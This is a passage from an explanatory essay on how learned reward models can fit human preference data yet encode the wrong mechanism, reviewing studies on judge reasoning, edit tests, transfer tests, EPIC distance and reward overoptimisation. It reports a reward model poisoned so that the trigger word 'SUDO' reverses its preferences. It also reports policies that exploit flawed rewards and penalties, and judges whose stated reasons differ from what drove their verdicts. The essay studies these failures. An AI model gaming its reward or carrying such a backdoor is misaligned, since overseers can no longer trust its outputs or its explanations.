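*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives another positive result. It proves that when a learner observes a slightly mistaken person in several environments, the learned reward transfers to new ones about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This requires that one reward close to the true one explain what she does in all the environments. Nora does not meet this condition. If we assume that she is unbiased, her behaviour in the mornings implies that getting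 up is worth less than 5 to her, and her behaviour in the evenings implies that it is worth more. A contradiction like this is useful because it shows that the assumed planner is wrong.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a person's biases did far more damage to a learner's estimates of her values when the learner treated them as random error than when it knew about them. For example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice the large one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that they are worth about the same to her.

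Two papers let the assumed amount of randomness vary. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it depends on which answers people are comparing. If an answer appeals to a known bias, the learner multiplies the score gap by a smaller number before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. For a gap of 1, lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.2 reduces the predicted share of people who choose the better answer from 73% to 55%, so a vote for the tempting answer changes the scores less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) sets the randomness separately for each feature of a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might watch the cup's path and forget about its tilt. The robot then asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to tilt, and treats the new demonstration as reliable about tilt and unreliable about the rest.

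Both methods give less weight to evidence that a bias may have distorted, but they can't correct for the direction of the bias. Someone who usually stays in bed appears to prefer staying in bed, however much randomness we assume. To infer that Nora would rather get up, we need a model of her bias or evidence from a situation where the bias has no effect, such as the evening before.

### If there is no fixed reward to find

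All of this work assumes that people have a reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. Tan and colleagues doubt that people have one. In their view, people construct preferences when they need them, from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health, and a single number for each outcome can't always represent those preferences.

One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 for moving should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A reward model trained on such choices can't represent this distinction. If people split evenly, it gives both options the same score, and a policy that maximises the score will then choose whichever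 has even a slight advantage.

Values that depend on a whole history are also hard to represent with a reward for each step. Whether handing over £20 keeps a promise depends on what the person said last week, so the description of the present has to include what was said. Developers can avoid this by scoring whole conversations, but that doesn't solve the problem of incomparable options.

Tan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting preferences, which may have gaps. They conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off. Comparing two summaries of the same article is plausibly such a task, but advising someone on whether to emigrate is not.

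If this is right, a learned reward can't reproduce numbers that were already in people's heads. It could still have the right mechanism by reproducing how people form a judgement, including which considerations they use, how they weigh them and what changes the weights. But that process has faults. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, which were irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. An accurate model of their values should leave out those digits, even though an accurate model of their choices has to include them.

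For a developer, a learned reward has the right mechanism for a given use if its scores depend on the considerations people would give as reasons for their judgements, in roughly the proportions they would endorse, and not on influences they would disown. People can help check this, unlike a hidden reward function, because we can ask them which influences they endorse. But their answers can change. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about risky choices, some of them changed their minds. A developer therefore has to decide whether to count a person's first answer or the one she gives after hearing the arguments, and he can't settle that by looking at her choices.

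## Reward models with equal accuracy and different results

In the earlier examples, the length and helpfulness rewards fitted the same comparisons because the longer answer was always better. Two such rewards can have the same preference accuracy even when the shorter answer is sometimes better. Suppose a developer tests two reward models on 1,000 comparisons, and the longer answer is better in 900 of them. One model judges content and picks the better answer 90% of the time, regardless of length. The other always picks the longer answer, so it is also right 90% of the time.

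| | Correct when the better answer is longer (900 pairs) | Correct when the better answer is shorter (100 pairs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Picks the longer answer | 900 | 0 | 90% |

Training doesn't reliably produce the first kind of model, because it strengthens whatever makes the recorded choices more probable. Length is easier to detect than a factual error, which takes knowledge to spot, so a network may learn to use length first. After that, only the 100 pairs in which the better answer is shorter train it not to rely on length, and a large network can memorise some of those. A network can also learn to rely on bullet points or agreement with the user's opinions if people tend to prefer answers that have them. Pairs in which the longer answer is worse are rare in the recorded choices, but policy training makes them common, because padding an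 answer is easier than improving it.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper also found that a higher score on RewardBench, a widely used test of preference accuracy, did not always lead to a better policy.

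### Two judges with nearly the same scores

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, also called judges, which are language models that write an assessment of two answers before naming the better one. The judges included Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. Lai and colleagues tested both on comparisons from HelpSteer3, PPE-Preference and *RewardBench 2* (2025). *RewardBench 2* describes accuracy as a prerequisite for good policy training but not a guarantee of it.

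| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of a score near 75% is about 1.4 points, so differences this small are weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

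Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B (the policy). For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was more than 40% to 60% longer than the fixed one, depending on length, so it could not earn reward by padding its answers without limit. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

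To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' reasons. In their illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers comfort and the other lectures about anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but credits its bullet points instead of its empathy. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

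spurious correctness = (correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference reasons) / (all correct verdicts)

A stricter measure, the fidelity score, counts a comparison only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. It equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% (0.741 × 0.600) and RRM-32B scores 30.6% (0.747 × 0.410).

Lai and colleagues trained policies with seven judges in all. A judge's fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with its policy's average test score, depending on the benchmark. For accuracy, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38.

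### How far to trust the stricter score

Seven policies are very few, and one of them has a large influence on the result. The correlations look quite different without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven judges | Fidelity, all seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
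| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better on every benchmark, but its lead is much smaller. With six policies, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0 to 0.98, and one around 0.90 runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. The six remaining judges are all versions of Qwen3, the same model family as the policy, so RRM-32B differs from them in family as well as in its reasons.

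One of the six is a partial counterexample to the idea that a judge with worse reasons trains a worse policy. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further as a judge, rewarding only correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 59.4 on the tests, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. However, the best policy (61.7) came from a judge with a high fidelity score, which Lai and colleagues had trained to match the reference reasons.

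The reference reasons are another weakness. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote them and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human reviewers. The other two benchmarks have no reviewer comments, so Gemini-3-Pro was told which answer was better and wrote its own justification, which may not be the reason people had. Gemini-3-Pro was also one of the judges tested, and it had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%). GPT-5-thinking was second each time, with 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. Gemini-3-Pro may simply be a good judge, but its verdicts on PPE-Preference were less accurate than those of RRM-32B.

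Lai and colleagues checked the grading against people in 53 cases and found good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of the grader's approvals that were right with the share of deserved approvals that it gave.) However, a grader that approved everything would score 0.75 if 60% of the reasons really matched, the rate for the judge in question. All 53 cases came from Qwen3-14B, so we can't tell from them whether the grader was fair to RRM-32B. The grader was told to reject vague reasons such as "A is more detailed than B", so it would fail a judge that examines the details but summarises them briefly. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict can have several valid justifications, but reply that the strongest models mostly agree with the reference reasons.

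In a parallel study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by using reasons that human experts wrote. They split the experts' comments into separate points, asked 19 language models for five reasons per comparison, and measured the share of the experts' points that each model recovered. In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the answer that named the product and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose that answer. o3 checked the length and found that the other answer never named the product, while o3-mini credited the preferred answer for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking whether the heading was true.

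Overall, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. Two language models used as graders gave nearly identical results, which makes it more credible that equally accurate judges can give very different reasons. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that rewarding only correct verdicts makes the reasons worse. After such training, the share of a judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

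The exact rates are less reliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 and found that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a correct verdict but a flawed critique 26.1% of the time. Lai and colleagues report 12.4% for the same model and dataset.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Even if the reference reasons were perfect, the reason a judge writes down might not be the one that determined its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), an explanation counts as faithful only if it reflects the features of the texts that determine the judge's ranking.

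Many explanations fail this standard. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the labels. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date than when it had the older one. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative pairs shifted by 71 points. The dates never appeared in either model's reasons. On the factual pairs, they did appear in the reasons of two of the six models, in 46% and 57% of cases, but those models' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points.

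A judge might therefore pass Lai and colleagues' test by writing about empathy when it actually responds to bullet points, or fail it in the reverse case. Spurious correctness measures what judges write, so it is only indirect evidence of how they reach their verdicts. Testing whether bullet points affect a judge's verdicts requires adding or removing them while keeping the rest of the answer the same. The measure could still serve as a warning sign if it predicts which judges will produce bad policies, but the evidence for that is limited to the seven policies.

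Many reward models give no reasons at all. They output a single number, so neither study's method applies to them.

### The same comparisons, different rewards

Reward models can also differ when developers train them on the same comparisons. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. For answers that people had preferred, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3.8 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point gap between two answers corresponds to an 88% predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

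Banerjee and colleagues showed that the ten models differed in the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, as well as in the scores themselves. This rules out the harmless possibility that the models differed only by a constant added to every score. It does not show how often the models ranked answers differently, because the gap would also vary if the models differed only in the scale of their scores, and they would then rank every pair the same way.

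The ten models were also less independent than the description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full model, froze it, and attached ten small output layers of 2,048 weights each. All ten scores came from the same internal representation of the text, so ten separately trained networks might well disagree more. But the output layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights.

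The base model, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model, is a bigger source of variation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built reward models from 40 language models using the same preference data. The best models scored up to 14% higher on RewardBench than Llama 3 models of similar size, which were the most popular choice at the time. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on what its base model learned from other text, as well as on the preference data.

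The base model can also influence a reward model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to variations of "Freedom" (the Llama version) and "Love" (the Gemma version).

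Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 comparisons from another collection, most of the gap disappeared. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

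Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a mistake. Most comparisons concern subjects such as code, facts and advice, and contain little information about whether people value freedom or love more. As with the reward classes discussed earlier, the data don't settle the choice, and here the base model strongly influences which one the reward model favors. More comparisons can help in this case, since the gap shrank as the data grew, but a developer who looks only at accuracy won't see the gap. It is less clear how much the difference matters for ordinary answers, which are much longer than one word.

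### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that two equally accurate reward models can produce different policies because one separates the policy's answers less clearly, so that the policy learns more slowly. A difference between the policies therefore doesn't by itself show that one of the reward models has the wrong mechanism.

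Suppose a policy can give only two answers, A and B. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each small step of training shifts the policy towards A in proportion to

(probability of A) × (probability of B) × (score of A − score of B)

If both answers have a probability of one half, scoring A at 1 and the other answer at 0 gives a policy gradient of 0.25, while scoring them at 0.1 and 0 gives 0.025. Both rewards are perfectly accurate, but the second needs ten times as many steps to bring the policy to the same probability of choosing A.

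Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy currently gives to a prompt. In the example, it is 0.25 for the first reward and 0.0025 for the second. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time needed to improve either the learned reward or the true reward is therefore ten times longer.

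To test the theory, they used an existing reward model as the true reward, in place of people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from elsewhere. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model and the true reward.

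| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect rewards worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

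These correlations rest on about as few cases as those of Lai and colleagues. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so only the artificial sixth model can separate the two explanations. The proof is a better reason to believe that variance matters. But variance alone is not enough. In another experiment, one publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

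Equally accurate reward models can also give wrong scores to different answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect, at least until training has gone on long enough. The helpful mistakes keep the policy from getting stuck on mediocre answers.

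Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (true score 0) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 50% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average score is 0.31. In a simple model, training changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability times the answer's score minus the average. That is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for the excellent one, so at first training mainly makes the mediocre answer more common. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer becomes more common.

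Shang and colleagues used this theory to weight mistakes by their expected harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### What a divergence can show

Slow learning does not explain the collapse under RRM-32B very well. When every reward is +1 or −1, the variance for a prompt is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of the policy's answers that the judge prefers to the fixed answer. The variance is 1 if the policy wins half the time and 0.36 if it wins 10% of the time, so it could easily have differed between the two judges. But low variance should slow the rise of both reward and quality. Here the reward rose steadily while quality fell, so RRM-32B must have preferred answers that were worse by the standards of the tests. It may have preferred them for bad reasons of the kind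 Lai and colleagues measured, or the policy may have found an unrelated weakness.

Slow learning is a more serious alternative explanation when one policy is better than another after the same amount of training. Further training can help distinguish the explanations. If the weaker policy catches up, its reward probably just slowed learning, whereas a rising reward with falling quality suggests that the reward is faulty.

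Another way to test a reward model is to draw several answers from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so differences in reward variance can't affect it. If two reward models pick answers of different quality from the same set, they must rank some of those answers differently. However, all the answers come from the starting model, so this test can miss faults that appear only in answers a policy learns to write during training.

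## Testing a learned reward by changing the situation

To find faults that ordinary comparisons miss, a developer has to use interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to one feature of a situation to test whether the output changes as expected under the supposed mechanism.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know whether her reward model scores answers by content or by length, and more comparisons from the same source can't settle it. She can take pairs in which the model chose the longer answer and pad the shorter one by repeating its sentences until it is the longer of the two. The model should keep its choice if it scores content and switch if it scores length. If, to allow for noise, we assume that a content-based model switches in 10% of pairs and a length-based model in 90%, each unchanged choice multiplies the odds in favour of content by 9, and three in a row multiply them by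 729.

She could have learned something similar by checking the model's accuracy on the pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. But those pairs may differ from the rest in other ways, for example by including more careless votes. Editing an answer lets her compare it with a near copy of itself, so a change in the model's ranking has fewer possible causes. She also needs no new votes, as long as people would agree that the edit doesn't change which answer is better.

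### Editing one feature of an answer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) made 28 kinds of edit to the comparisons in RewardBench and measured how far the accuracy of ten leading reward models fell. Some edits put quotation marks around the text or added typos, and others paraphrased it or renamed variables in code. Because such edits can make an answer slightly worse, the study usually applied the same edit to both answers and checked only whether the model still ranked them correctly. Accuracy fell substantially for all kinds of model, in many cases to below 50%.

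The clearest case is mathematics in RewardBench, where every correct solution put its final result in a box and every wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to 0%, so content still determined most verdicts, but the original scores overstated how well models recognised correct mathematics. Among the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits tested.

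Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

| Category | Original pairs, standard training | Original pairs, with penalty | Edited pairs, standard training | Edited pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
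| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

A developer who looked only at the original pairs would have chosen the standard model in every category. But when each model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, or to pick such answers for further training, the model with the penalty led to answers that won more often, in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases used in training, which may have slightly favored the model with the penalty.

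Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a bad reward model can also pass. A model that rewards length would pass any paraphrase test that keeps the length the same, and a model that gave every answer the same score would always be consistent. The edit therefore has to change the feature on which the rival rewards disagree. A developer also needs edits that should change the ranking, such as inserting a factual error into the better answer.

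Features such as tone are harder to edit cleanly. A developer can ask a language model to make an answer more cheerful and change nothing else, but it will often correct the spelling too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They compare the rewritten answer with a second rewrite that restores the original feature, so that both texts have had their spelling corrected:

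effect of a feature = average of (score of the rewritten text with the feature − score of the rewritten text without it)

The method was tested on film reviews, with typos added to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have no effect on its score. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Judging by that rewrite alone, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct.

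On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that length bias may be largely an artefact of such comparisons. This caution applies to the correlations between length and score reported earlier, because longer answers are often better. But their method is probably weakest for length. It assumes that the unintended changes are the same whether an answer is lengthened or shortened, but lengthening tends to add detail and shortening tends to remove it, so these changes don't cancel. The result also depends on whether the rewriter adds useful detail or padding. And an average effect of zero could come from a reward model that favours length in half its verdicts and penalises it in the other half.

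*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the worst case instead of the average. For each pair of answers that a reward model ranked correctly, a program found the words the scores were most sensitive to and had GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the ranking flipped or 15 rounds had passed. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The table shows the results on a set of conversations about harmful requests.

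| Reward model | Accuracy before edits | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases | Flipped by trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |

The 41% in the first row is the share of pairs for which a determined search found a rewording that flipped the verdict, not the share of verdicts that ordinary paraphrases flip. Ordinary paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' standard model by 5 to 12 percentage points. The worst case still matters, because policy training is also a search for high scores. Some of the flips may be reasonable, however. One of the added phrases is a warning that the answer "may be harmful or misleading", which might well put a person off.

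The model in the last row has a flaw that edit tests can miss. Other researchers had deliberately falsified 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt would reverse its preferences. Without that word, it was the most accurate of the four models and the least affected by the other edits. A developer who didn't test that word would have ranked it first.

### Moving the reward to a new situation

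In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to train agents, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how the coin was always on the right, so an agent could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, and agents often ran past it to its usual place. Training had rewarded the agents for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct throughout and the fault was in the policy.

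A learned reward could contain the same confusion, because a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end agree in every level where the coin is at that end. To check, a developer can move the coin, record one run that collects it and one that misses it but reaches the end, and see which run the learned reward scores higher. Training a new agent on the reward and watching where it runs wouldn't show her whether the reward or the agent had the wrong goal.

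In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found learned rewards with faults of this kind. They used three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they also used to generate the preferences. For each task, they fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward.

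| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored the worse policy higher in all three tasks, so the reward itself was wrong. If policy training alone had failed, the reward would have scored the better policy higher.

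The true reward for the feeding robot depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and in almost all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The rewards −|d| and −d are equal while the spoon is in front of the mouth, but at 10 cm behind it, the first is −10 and the second is +10. The learned reward resembled the second, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

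Although the task had not changed, the policy left the region that the comparisons covered because the learned reward was higher outside it. Similarly, faster movement went with slightly higher reward in the reaching robot's data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds that the comparisons had never included.

Better accuracy did not reliably prevent such failures. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Missing information was even more harmful. In one version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the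 reward but not to do the task.

A transfer test needs someone who can say what the right behaviour is in the new situation. This judgement is easy with a coin or a spoon, but harder when an assistant gives advice on a matter people have not thought about. A pass also covers only the change the developer tried. A reward that passes with the coin at the left-hand end may still fail in a level with two coins.

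### Measuring the distance to a known reward

It would be convenient to compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because scaling or potential shaping can make the numbers very different without changing which policy is best. Adam Gleave and colleagues solved this problem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) with a measure called EPIC. It converts each reward to a standard form that removes the effects of potential shaping, and then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen collection of steps:

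distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

The result depends heavily on the chosen steps, known as the coverage distribution. For rewards that depend only on where a step leads, such as the two spoon rewards, the standard form only subtracts a constant from each, so we can calculate the distance directly from their correlation.

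| Spoon positions included | Correlation between −d and −\|d\| | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Only in front of the mouth | 1 | 0 |
| Equally in front and behind | 0 | 0.71 |
| Only behind the mouth | −1 | 1 |

Tien and colleagues saw such a reversal. When they measured EPIC on the steps used for reward learning, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned without noise, but they were further from it when EPIC was measured on the steps taken during policy training. To predict how a policy will behave with EPIC, a developer therefore has to include the states that the policy will visit, which she may not know until she has trained it.

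A more basic limit is that EPIC compares two functions, and nobody can write down the function that describes what people value. In a simulation, the researcher has the true reward because she invented it, but with real people she can only measure the distance between two learned rewards. A large distance shows that at least one is wrong about some of the chosen steps, but not which one. A small distance is weak evidence that either is right, because both may have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

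### Training a new policy on the reward

Researchers who train simulated robots with learned rewards often train the reward and the policy together. The policy acts, people or a program compare its attempts, the comparisons update the reward, and the cycle repeats. The final policy may be good even if the final reward is not, because new comparisons corrected the reward's errors as the policy encountered them.

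In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) test a learned reward separately from the policy that was trained alongside it. They freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and score that policy with the true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse.

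They suggest that the well-trained policy produced mostly good attempts, so the comparisons contained little information about the clumsy early behaviour of a new policy. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. In a small grid world, more training had no significant effect of this kind.

Another of their environments had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained its rewards, and a neural network could by accident give some spot there a very high score. With a single network as the reward, many new policies did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks seldom gave accidental high scores to the same spot, and averaging shrank those scores. The original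 policies performed about the same in both cases, so the difference showed only after retraining.

Retraining can fail even when the learned reward ranks behaviour correctly, because the policy may learn from it too slowly. To tell this case from a wrong reward, a developer can score the failed policy and a known good one with the learned reward, as in the last column of Tien and colleagues' results. If the good policy scores higher, training failed to find it, and if the failed policy scores higher, the reward ranks them wrongly. Successful retraining doesn't prove that the reward is right, since the earlier sections gave many examples of wrong rewards that lead to the right policy.

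### Strong optimisation as a search for errors

Longer or stronger training makes the same procedure more likely to find the reward's mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers is bad but contains a phrase that earns it the highest possible score. A randomly drawn pair includes such an answer only 0.2% of the time, so the flaw can lower preference accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the developer draws ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, she gets one of these bad answers about 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 draws and over 99% with 5,000.

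Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. At first both scores rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

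gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selection has moved the answers from those of the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The smaller model's score does not reflect this decline, so it cannot be used to find the peak.

Errors also seem to be more common among high-scoring answers. McKinney and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human preferences less accurately as the answers' scores rose. A developer can check for this cheaply by asking people to compare only very high-scoring answers.

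More recent work has made rewards more robust but has not removed the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward function using feedback. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood glucose monitoring. In the glucose simulation, however, the new policy performed worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They recommend using the same number of steps both times. This is sensible for anyone who only needs the policy, but the decline is evidence that the repaired reward still contained errors that the shorter training had not exposed.

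Another common remedy is to penalise a policy more the further its behaviour moves from the training data. When Tien and colleagues tried this, performance became even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

Optimisation tests can find faults that nobody thought to look for, which is their main advantage over edits. But someone still has to recognise the result as bad. A spinning arm is obviously wrong, but an answer that persuades its readers of something false may get a high score from both the reward model and the people who check it. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, so the result applies only up to the amount of optimisation the developer tried.

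### Removing the information people use

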